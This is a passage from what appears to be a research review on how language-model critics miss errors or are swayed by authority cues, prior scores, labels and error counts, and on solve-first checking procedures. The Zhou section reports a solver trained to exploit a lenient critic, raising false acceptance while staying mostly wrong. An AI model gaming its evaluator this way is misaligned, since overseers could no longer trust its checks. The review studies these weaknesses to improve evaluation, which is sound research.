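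Wrong arithmetic lowered the scores of small models most. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95 to 39 percent and GPT 5.2 from 99 to 92, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall. The results for units are less reliable because some models may have lost marks for giving a correct amount in an unexpected unit. The corrupted solutions were still mathematically valid (for example, they converted minutes to seconds), and many questions did not specify a unit for the answer.

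The models' replies suggest that they treated the text as something they had been given. Gemini's correction, for example, referred to a typo in "the partial solution". This makes the experiment more like putting a draft in the prompt than inserting a thought into the model's own reasoning.

Larger models seem better at resisting errors in their work on a problem, but no better at noticing that they have drifted to a different one. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that size helped most clearly with wrong arithmetic, and von Recum and colleagues also found that larger models recovered better. Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend, but with irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts rather than incorrect attempts at the right question. A model that can do harder mathematics is more likely to spot a wrong sum, but that ability doesn't help it notice that it is solving the wrong problem.

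### The self-correction blind spot

A model that fails to correct an inserted error may lack the knowledge to recognize it. To rule this out, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. When the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1 and gave the answer as 3, the model corrected the user at length. When the user only asked the question and the experiment inserted 3 at the start of the model's reply, the model ended its reply without correcting the answer.

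Tsui's measure of this difference is the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is the user's and 20 percent when it is the model's own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75 percent. A blind spot of 0 means the model reaches the right answer equally often in both cases.

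The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. The tests included trivial questions, school-level word problems with planted errors, and harder mathematics with errors that language models had actually made. Two commercial models also had large blind spots, 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With long reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5 to 79.3 percent, not far below its 89.4 percent with long reasoning on. The model scored only if it produced the right answer, so just rejecting more steps would not have been enough. But every test item contained an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

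Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which is full of corrections. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at least half the examples contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets cut its blind spot by 76 percent.

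Models may fail to correct errors in their own replies because they can stop once a reply contains an answer, whereas they have to respond to a user's message. This explanation is simpler than excessive trust in their own work, and it fits the effect of "Wait", which prevents the model from stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes both the apparent author and the position of the error.

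Tsui also altered the internal activity of two small models so that they processed the error in their own reply more like text from a user. The models then corrected the error more often. This shows that a model's internal record of who is speaking affects correction, but not whether it does so by changing how much the model trusts the text or by signalling that a reply is due. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes started a new reply before making the correction.

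The blind spot also matters much less for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui put models' own uncorrected errors in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. This agrees with the earlier evidence on shared errors.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If an error is easier to see outside the model's own reply, it might help to move finished work into a new conversation before reviewing it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and each received five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in four ways. The table shows the percentage of planted errors it found, the percentage of its findings that were planted errors, and F1, which combines the two.

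| Review | Errors found | Findings that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

A fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its small advantage over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

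In the first version of the paper, Song claimed a clear advantage there too. Song later excluded one of the three runs of the single review because most of that run's recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files. Without that run, the advantage was no longer significant.

Even the comparison that survived is confounded, because Claude wrote its reviews in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one. The errors were also planted, so the earlier conversation probably contained no reasoning in their favour. A fresh session might help more with an error that the model had reached through its own reasoning. But every kind of review missed more than 70 percent of the errors, so the results give little reason to think that a new conversation is enough to make a model a good critic of its own work.

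### What this means for a critic of someone else's solution

A critic usually receives the candidate solution in the user's message, which is where Tsui's models corrected errors best. The blind spot therefore cannot explain why critics miss many of the mistakes in other models' solutions.

The blind spot could affect a critic that restates the solution step by step, because it may copy a wrong step into its own reasoning and then be less likely to question that step. Similarly, a critic that begins with the verdict "correct", as GPT-4 did in the bookstore example, has to contradict itself to report an error. This is a plausible explanation of how a critic becomes anchored, but none of these experiments tested it. A direct test would insert a copy of the wrong step, or an early verdict, into a critic's reasoning and compare the result with that of a critic that had only read the solution.

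Yang and colleagues' recognition test comes closest to the critic's task. They showed the models an incorrect thought, asked whether it solved the question correctly and told them not to solve the question themselves. All the models did much worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch. They were much better at recognising correct thoughts, which suggests that they judge leniently. However, the correct thoughts came from questions that similar models had solved and may have been easier to judge.

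This is weak evidence of anchoring because the models were forbidden to solve the question, which is the most obvious way to find an error. The smallest model often ignored the ban, and 62 percent of its mistakes on incorrect thoughts came from answering the question instead of giving a verdict.

Long reasoning should make a critic less vulnerable, because reasoning models have almost no blind spot and are better at locating errors. Von Recum and colleagues compared how often models found the first wrong step in a solution. On multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44 percent of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 91 percent. On logical deduction, the figures were 41 and 83 percent.

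The strength of the model that continues the reasoning also seems to matter more than which model began it. When QwQ-32B took over altered reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached the right answer on 97.1 percent of the problems, compared with 99.3 percent when it continued its own altered reasoning. The small model was right on only about 67 percent, even when it took over from QwQ-32B.

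### Correct solutions that models discard

*Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif, July 2025) found that models often do not adopt a correct solution placed in their reasoning, so they do not simply follow whatever appears there. In preliminary tests of three open reasoning models on the AIME 2024 contest, the researchers interrupted each model's reasoning at many points and inserted the full correct solution, usually introduced by the word "Alternatively".

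The models often kept writing at length after the solution, and sometimes rejected it and gave a wrong answer. One accepted the correct answer, 315, only after writing almost 3,000 more tokens (words or pieces of words), and mentioned the time it had left as a reason. The researchers saw only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the solution from some point in its reasoning onward.

The paper treats the extra text as a fault, but a model that has not yet understood a solution should check it before accepting it. The real failures are the wrong final answers, and the paper gives examples of these but does not report how often they occurred overall. One of the three models had only 1.5 billion parameters and may have been unable to follow the solutions to some of the problems.

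Li and Goyal found something similar in a second test. They chose questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its reasoning with part of a correct solution from a stronger model. On mathematics questions that were this hard for every model tested, no model solved more than 9.2 percent. On questions chosen separately for each model, the models solved an average of 26.7 percent, but 18.6 percent of the inserted passages already contained the right answer. The models often failed to recognise that answer and went on to give a wrong one.

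A critic with the same weakness would reject correct solutions to problems it cannot solve, as GPT-4o did with the hard probability problem described earlier.

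## Experiments that vary a solution's claimed authority, confidence or earlier score

Some researchers keep a solution's content fixed and change only an accompanying cue, such as a label naming the author, a more confident tone or a note of an earlier verdict. If the checking model's verdict then changes more than it would by chance, the cue must have caused the change.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, describe this design for critics that compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program. The critic sees the pair with no labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, or with badges that look credible but carry no information. In a fifth version, the researchers swap the labels and later reveal the true ones. A critic is "cue-invariant" if the labels make no difference:

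P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts)

Tapwal and colleagues apply the same standard to critics' explanations, because a critic's verdict can stay the same while its reasons change to fit the label. They found that labels and empty badges both had substantial effects.

Critics also change some verdicts for no reason at all. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the chance changes:

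excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat

The correction matters for some models. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 percent of its verdicts when it was simply asked the same thing again.

### When it is reasonable to follow a cue

Like a candidate solution, a cue can be evidence. Suppose a doctor answers four-option medical questions correctly 90 percent of the time, and spreads the mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. If a model gives option B a probability of p before hearing that the doctor chose B, the probability afterwards should be:

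0.9p / [0.9p + (0.1/3)(1 − p)]

A model that favours A but gives B a 20 percent chance should now raise B to 87 percent and switch to it. A model that gives A a 99 percent chance, and divides the rest equally among the other options, should raise B to only about 8 percent and keep A.

The researchers choose which answer the doctor endorses, so the endorsement is much weaker evidence than it appears to be, but the model has no access to this information. A switch to a wrong answer is therefore clearly unjustified only if the model had good reason for high confidence in its original answer.

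### Expert endorsements shown to solvers

In *Who Endorsed It?* (January 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam tested how 11 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters responded to endorsements when answering multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line saying that a person thought a particular option was correct. They gave the person one of four ranks and tested endorsements of both right and wrong options.

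The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. With no endorsement, the model correctly answered 54.3 percent of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Endorser | Accuracy change, right option endorsed | Accuracy change, wrong option endorsed | Answers unchanged, wrong option endorsed | Entropy change, wrong option endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
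| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points | 80.0% | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | 79.7% | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | 75.8% | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 38.6% | −0.261 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, so lower entropy means a more confident model. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 18.7 percent and the model became more confident, whereas wrong endorsements from the other three made it less confident.

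The model's accuracy fell by almost 13 points when a first-year student endorsed the right option, so it seems to have used the student's opinion as evidence against that answer. Two Gemma models also did worse in this case, and slightly better when the student endorsed a wrong option.

Comparing endorsers of different ranks with one another is safer than comparing them with the unaltered question, because adding any line can change a model's answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MedQA rose by 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option and fell by 6 points when a physician did. The student's authority can hardly explain the rise, so the 24-point difference between the two is a better estimate of the effect of rank than either change alone.

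The experiment by Mammen and colleagues doesn't really test their conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible to endorsements as other models. They read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the option letters, instead of letting it write, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. Without any endorsement, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7 percent on MedQA, about what guessing among four options would give.

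### Deference to a source and agreement with a user

In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), Kumar and Chopra asked models trivia questions that the models had answered correctly without a cue, and let them write their answers. They reported that a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" made seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, abandon between 45 and 88 percent of their correct answers. Every version of the note named the same wrong answer, but in all five open models the hedged version had the least effect and the "verified" version had the most.

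The models were usually less willing to accept the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. But the two notes also differed in stated confidence, because the user was only "pretty sure". A better-matched test of three open models attributed the same quoted claim to either a verified expert source or the user. The source still had more influence, by 20 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, 34 in OLMo-3.1-32B and 50 in GPT-OSS-20B. Stated expertise could explain part of this gap, since only the source was called an expert.

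Kumar and Chopra then asked whether the models process the two cues differently. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The average difference between the lists for prompts with and without a cue gives a direction, v, which the researchers scale to length 1. They can then remove the part of any list h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The table shows how this changed the rate at which models gave the endorsed wrong answer, in percentage points.

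| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In the first two models, removing a direction mainly affected the cue that had produced it. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did, so only the user direction was specific to its own cue. The researchers chose where to intervene in each model by looking for large effects, which probably inflates the figures somewhat.

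Training against sycophancy may therefore leave deference to sources mostly intact. This matters when a critic's prompt includes search results or a note that another system has verified the solution. But a critic that ignored all sources would do worse, and Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models with the direction removed could still learn from a correct source.

### Authority shown to critics

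The results for critics are less consistent. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (April 2025), Wang, Lou and colleagues attached statements of authority to wrong answers and tested five models as critics, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In four datasets, the critic chose between two replies, and its choice counted as right if it matched the human preference. In the other four, it chose among ten possible answers to a factual question.

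| Dataset | Average accuracy without cue | With authority on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO (preferences) | 66% | 74% |
| Orca-DPO (preferences) | 71% | 73% |
| Py-DPO (preferences) | 75% | 74% |
| Truthy-DPO (preferences) | 65% | 64% |
| Mathematics | 61% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 55% | 39% |
| History | 68% | 51% |
| Psychology | 77% | 66% |

Choosing among ten options is closer to solving a problem than to judging a solution, because there is no written reasoning to examine. The factual results therefore mostly repeat the finding for solvers.

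The 8-point gain on Emerton-DPO is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may prompt the critic to check more thoroughly. Some of the gain may also be noise, because in a separate test of majority opinion the same five models averaged 73 percent on unaltered Emerton-DPO pairs, only one point below their 74 percent with the authority cue. The losses on factual questions are less likely to be noise, since they are still 10 points or more when measured against the baselines from the majority-opinion test.

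Critics may also mark an answer down just for having a citation. In that case, a citation on the worse answer would make the critic look more accurate without any extra checking. Lukassen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by adding invented citations to either the better or the worse of two answers. They mainly tested eight "typed decision models", most of them language models retrained to return a probability for each option instead of text. The median model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41 percent when the better answer had it. More thorough checking should have raised accuracy in both cases.

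In the same study, a citation on the better answer had a similar effect on the five ordinary critics from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Distrust of citations is therefore the most likely explanation of any real gain in Wang and colleagues' experiment, especially as both studies drew on the same public preference datasets.

Such distrust may be sensible, because some of the invented citations were absurd. One quoted Nelson Mandela to support an answer about a bird leaving its nest. But critics would need to distrust the citation without rejecting a good answer because of it. Most cues in Lukassen and colleagues' study mainly changed close decisions. Typed decision models reversed 30 percent of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9. A citation on the better answer was one of the exceptions, and often reversed confident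 verdicts too.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) found a similar distrust when models responded to single statements. They paired true and false statements with real or fabricated citations and compared the error rates with those for uncited statements. Fabricated citations increased errors on true statements in all seven models, by 3 points in DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 points in Llama 3.1 8B. These citations reduced errors on false statements by 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini.

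The citation seems to have made those three models more likely to call a statement wrong, whether or not it was true. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false statements. Real citations also increased errors on true statements in six of the seven models, so the models were not just detecting fake citations. A language model graded the replies, and it may have marked some as wrong because of what they said about the source rather than the statement.

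Labels that name an author, however, seem to affect critics much as they affect solvers. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that critics most preferred answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. The critics rarely mentioned the label in their explanations, so the explanations would not reveal its influence.

A claim of authority can therefore change the outcome for critics as well as solvers, but not reliably in the same direction. One reason may be that an expert endorsement or author label appears in the prompt, where there is little reason to doubt it, whereas a citation is part of the answer being checked. The source's prestige also matters for some forms of the claim and not others. Rank had a large effect in Mammen and colleagues' experiment, but Khurana and colleagues found almost no difference between citations to high-ranking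 and low-ranking journals.

Critics may also have become better at ignoring the crudest cues. When Wang and colleagues told models that most people preferred the worse answer, average accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell from 73 to 35 percent. None of the 2026 critics that Lukassen and colleagues tested clearly showed this bias. In one published reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim that 90 percent of people preferred the worse answer and dismissed it as not a measure of accuracy.

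### Assertive and hedged answers

A solution can also suggest authority through its tone. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions so that the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one sounded doubtful. Three critics then had to choose the right answer in each pair.

| Critic | No remedy | Warning before judging | Review after judging |
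|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

The warning described the bias and told the critic to ignore how certain each answer sounded. In the review, the critic examined its first choice for signs of the bias and then chose again. For gpt-oss-120b and Gemma, both remedies removed about half the errors.

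Yin and colleagues do not report how the critics did on the original pairs, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with tone. Even if the critics would have made no errors on those pairs, the rewriting lowered their accuracy by at most 1 percentage point for Claude and about 7 or 8 for the others. The manipulation may also have been weak. In one published pair, one statement calls it an "indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death, while the other says that nothing in particular happens to them and does not sound doubtful.

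The remedies may be less effective than they look, because the assertive answer was always wrong. A critic that responded to the warning by choosing whichever answer sounded less certain would have scored 100 percent. Testing whether the warning removed the bias or reversed it would also require pairs in which the assertive answer is right.

The same problem affects their test of authority, in which the wrong answers cited invented academic sources and the right ones sounded casual. The critics did much worse on this test. Claude chose correctly 78.8 percent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2 percent and Gemma 51.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. The warning raised these figures to 90.6, 82.8 and 74.8 percent, and the review raised them to 84.4, 82.4 and 65.6 percent.

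Differences between the experiments might explain why these results seem to conflict with the distrust of citations that Lukassen and colleagues found. Yin and colleagues changed both the right and the wrong answers, so a critic might reject a right answer because it ends with "not totally sure though". They also wrote the sources into the argument of the wrong answers, while Lukassen and colleagues added theirs in parentheses at the end.

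The review corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 errors on the authority test, compared with 62 for the warning. One question was which link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude chose the answer that the paper had documented a link between vaccination and autism. On review, it noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it still found no bias in its choice, reasoning that this answer addressed the question more directly.

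Emotional tone can have a larger effect than assertiveness. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent, and ordinary critics were also vulnerable. However, both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer, so an angry rewrite may really have removed some of its advantage by making it less clear.

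### An earlier score

In August 2026, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how earlier scores affected eight models acting as critics. The models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a text needed at least 4 to be accepted. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, the "anchored" condition, it included the attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from below 4. The table compares the third condition with the first.

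| Critic | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop averaged about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews. All the earlier scores were below the passing mark, so the experiment does not show whether a high earlier score would make a critic accept a bad text.

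The design also does not isolate the effect of the score. The anchored prompt differs from the revision prompt in layout and includes an attempt number as well as a score. Even without a score, "Attempt 4" suggests that three earlier versions failed. To separate these causes, the researchers would need a prompt with the same layout and attempt number but no score, or with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

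Two smaller tests of GPT-4.1 suggest that the earlier score and the rest of the note both matter. For one piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and to 4.36 with the full note. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, unlike in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, where the size of the number mattered. But for a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. Telling the model to disregard the note reduced that slope to about zero, yet the average drop stayed almost the same, at 0.46 points compared with 0.43, so something other than the size of the earlier score must have caused the drop that remained.

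### An earlier label

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a company that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each case into one of three classes, and an older model had classified about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then classified them again.

The older model had mislabeled 222 cases. GPT-4.1 labeled 48 of them (21.6 percent) correctly without a note, and 25 (11.3 percent) when the note included the old label. It chose the same wrong label as the older model in 146 cases without the note and in 181 with it. Most of the repeated mistakes were therefore ones that GPT-4.1 also made without the note, and the note added 35 more.

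The note again changed several things at once, but the other 219 cases give better evidence about the label's effect. The older model had classified these correctly, so for each the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

| GPT-4.1's answer | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
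| Right label | 167 | 150 |
| The wrong label in the note | 25 | 41 |
| The other wrong label | 27 | 28 |

Almost all the extra errors matched the label in the note. An attempt number or an unfamiliar layout might make a model less accurate, but neither could steer it toward one randomly chosen label. This is some of the clearest evidence that an earlier verdict can anchor a critic, although it comes from one model and one classification task.

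Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step led it to correct more of the older model's mistakes, but the note still reduced its corrections from 36.9 to 22.5 percent. When the prompt warned it to disregard the note, its accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4 percent whether or not the note was present. On the 222 others, the note still lowered corrections from 29.7 to 22.5 percent. If the critic doesn't need the earlier verdict, leaving it out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

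### Telling a critic how many errors to find

A prompt can also suggest a verdict by saying how many errors a text contains. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, July 2026) tested this on 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors. The prompt gave the critic an error count that was two too high or two too low.

If the critics had simply repeated the number in each of the two prompts, their counts would have differed by 4. The actual difference was 3.74 for GPT-4o, 3.28 for GPT-5.4, 3.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was only 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the Gemini models were not more accurate, because they reported two to three errors too few with either prompt.

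Knowing the true number of errors hardly helped the critics find them. In a follow-up with 83 of the passages, Yang compared a prompt that gave the true number with one that gave none. Giving the number raised the score for reporting it correctly by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

A critic told how many errors to expect can report that many without finding the real ones. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when it wasn't told how many there were, changing "theirselves" to "themselves". When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five others, four of which were supposed spaces before punctuation marks. In another passage with four errors, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a low number reduced the errors it reported from 11 to 2.

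Yang points out that the critics may only have been following instructions. A critic told that a text has exactly six errors and asked to find them may list six without believing the number, so this result is weaker evidence of anchoring than the randomly chosen label. Whether or not the critic believes the number, if it is told that a solution has one mistake, it may stop after finding a trivial one, and if it is told there are several, it may reject a correct solution for faults it has made up.

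## Experiments that make the critic solve the problem first

A critic that approves solutions without working out the answer might do better if its instructions make it work out the answer first. OpenAI's *Prompt Engineering* (2023), a guide to writing instructions for language models, recommends this and gives an example about the cost of a solar power installation. Land costs $100 per square foot and panels cost $250 per square foot. Maintenance costs a flat $100,000 a year plus $10 per square foot. For an installation of x square feet, the total for the first year is:

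100x + 250x + (100,000 + 10x) = 360x + 100,000

A student writes 100x instead of 10x for maintenance and gets 450x + 100,000, which for 1,000 square feet would be $550,000 instead of $460,000. When asked only whether the student's solution was correct, the model replied that it was. When told to work out its own solution before deciding, it got 360x + 100,000 and pointed out the mistake. Isa Fulford of OpenAI and Andrew Ng also teach this example in a short course, *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*.

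The example illustrates the advice but is weak evidence for it. The model's first reply was only a verdict, so any written check might have caught the error. The model's own solution also looks like an edited copy of the student's. It has the same opening sentence and the same three numbered lines, and only the maintenance cost and the total differ. A model that "solves" a problem this way could easily keep a less obvious mistake.

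OpenAI wrote the advice with GPT-4 in mind. Reasoning models may solve the problem in their chain of thought without being told to. OpenAI's current *Prompt engineering* guide warns that these models might need different prompts.

### How solve-first critics work

The 2023 guide also describes a stricter version for tutoring software. The software first sends the model the problem alone, so the student's attempt cannot bias the model's solution. It then sends the student's attempt for comparison, and finally asks for a hint that doesn't give away the answer. Researchers have tried several such procedures, which differ in what the critic can see and how it reaches a verdict.

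| Procedure | What the critic does | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solving in the same prompt | Reads the problem and the candidate solution, writes its own solution, then compares them | The critic's judgement |
| Committing first | Reads both, but must state its own final answer in a fixed format before using the candidate | Whether the two answers match |
| Blind solving | Answers the problem before the candidate appears in its prompt | Whether the answers match, or the critic's judgement with its own answer as a reference |
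| Predicting each step | Reads the problem and the candidate's earlier steps, predicts the next step, then reads the real one | The critic's judgement of each difference |

*MathMistake Checker* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses step prediction to grade photographs of handwritten homework. The software converts the handwriting to text and puts the lines in order. A language model then receives the problem and the student's first steps, and predicts the concepts, approach and calculation in the next step. It receives the student's version of that step only after writing down its prediction. It then extracts the same elements from the student's step, labels any differences as mistakes and comments on the student's reasoning so far.

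Because the critic predicts every step, this procedure can locate an error as well as detect it. It gives less protection than blind solving, though, because the critic still sees the earlier steps. If the critic misses a wrong equation in step 2, it will base its prediction for step 3 on that equation. It may also mark a valid but unexpected step as a mistake, although Zhang and colleagues want their system to accept unusual methods. Their paper is a demonstration without accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how common either problem is.

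Step prediction also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to make a prediction and a comparison for every line. Blind solving needs only one extra answer per problem, which the critic can reuse for every candidate solution to that problem.

Off-the-shelf tools rarely use the strict procedures. In September 2026, Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated critics, examined the default critic prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Of the 24 prompts for tasks where a critic could commit to an answer in advance, none required the critic to do this and then accept only solutions that matched its answer. Nine told the critic to work through the problem when it could already see the candidate solution. All nine came from a single prompt that developers had copied from one another, including its typo.

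### A controlled comparison

In July 2026, Zhou compared several of these procedures using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the critic. The problems came from GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. Another copy of Qwen3-4B, which had been rewarded in training for solutions the critic accepted, wrote the candidate solutions. The table shows how often the critic accepted this copy's wrong solutions.

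| Procedure | Problems in the test | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 128 | 0.89 |
| Instruction to solve the problem first and reject if uncertain | 128 | 0.719 |
| Committing first, with the candidate in view | 128 | 0.012 |
| Blind solving | 1,319 | 0.010 |

About 90 of the 128 candidate solutions were wrong, so a rate of 1.2 percent means the critic accepted about one of them. With so few solutions, the true rate could be as high as 6 percent, which is still far below 71.9 percent. The critic could solve 93 percent of the problems, so shared errors explain at most 7 of those 71.9 percentage points.

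On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the ordinary critic accepted 96.5 percent of right solutions and 90.6 percent of wrong ones. When the critic first solved each problem blind, it accepted 97 percent of right solutions and 1 percent of wrong ones. Its d', a measure of how well it distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones, rose from about 0.5 to 4.2. A stricter threshold could not have produced this result, because it would have made the critic reject more right solutions too.

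The way Zhou produced the wrong solutions makes the contrast larger than it would normally be. For each training question, the solver wrote four answers, the critic scored them, and training made the solver more likely to write the kind of answer the critic had accepted. In two rounds, this raised the ordinary critic's false acceptance rate on the full test set from 65 to 91 percent, while the solver's accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. The solver had learned to exploit the ordinary critic but had no training against a critic that commits first, so the 0.719 is not a typical error rate for critics that are told to solve first.

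However, this training explains only part of the contrast. The ordinary critic accepted 65 percent of the wrong solutions that the solver wrote before the training, while the blind critic accepted 1.2 percent.

Zhou also handicapped the solver by turning off its long reasoning and asking for the final answer before the working, so it solved only about a fifth of the problems. Most of the problems it got wrong were therefore ones the same model could solve easily with room to reason. If the solver reasoned as well as the critic, the critic would face harder problems and share more of the solver's errors, so solving first would help it less.

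### What caused the improvement?

Zhou attributes the improvement to commitment. The procedures for the critic told to solve first and the critic that committed first also differed in at least two other ways, although Zhou writes that commitment was the only difference.

The ordinary critic had very little room to reason, because Zhou limited its reply to 256 tokens and specified a format that put the score before the explanation. The prompt already told the critic to solve the problem independently, but a critic that gives its score first has no room to work out a solution beforehand. The stronger instruction to solve first was added to this prompt, so it probably had the same difficulty. The critic that committed to an answer first must have had room to reason, because it was right 97 percent of the time, whereas Qwen3-4B solved only about 20 percent of the problems when it had to answer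 before showing any working.

The rule for accepting a solution also changed. The ordinary critic could accept any solution, but the critic that committed to an answer first could accept only a solution whose answer matched its own. This prevents a lenient critic from working out that the answer is 28 and then approving an answer of 27 as nearly right.

To separate these causes, a researcher would have to allow every critic the same amount of reasoning and vary only whether it must state its own answer and whether a match with the solution's answer decides the verdict. Without that test, the experiment shows that the whole procedure works very well on these problems, but not which part matters most.

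The critic wrote its committed answers with the candidate solutions in view, and only about 4 of the 128 were wrong. Even if all of these were on problems where the candidate was wrong, the critic still solved about 95 percent of those problems, which is no worse than its accuracy when it worked alone. Seeing a wrong solution therefore hardly affected its calculation. The ordinary critic probably accepted wrong solutions because it approved them without calculating anything, not because the candidate had distorted its calculation.

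A candidate solution can still distort the critic's calculation. GPT-4, for example, copied a chatbot's miscount even though Zheng and colleagues had prompted it to solve the problem first. GSM8K problems may be too easy for this to happen often to a model like Qwen3-4B.

Zhou also tries to measure how much the candidate influenced the critic that was told to solve first. The excess of its false acceptance rate over the bound is Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. This excess can be no larger than the average change that seeing the candidate makes to the probabilities of the critic's own answers. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts such a change into a minimum amount of shared information:

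information ≥ 2Δ² = 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. As Zhou acknowledges, the calculation depends on the same matching rule as the bound, and a critic that has to give its score first probably doesn't follow that rule. If the critic never produced its own answer, there was no answer for the candidate to influence.

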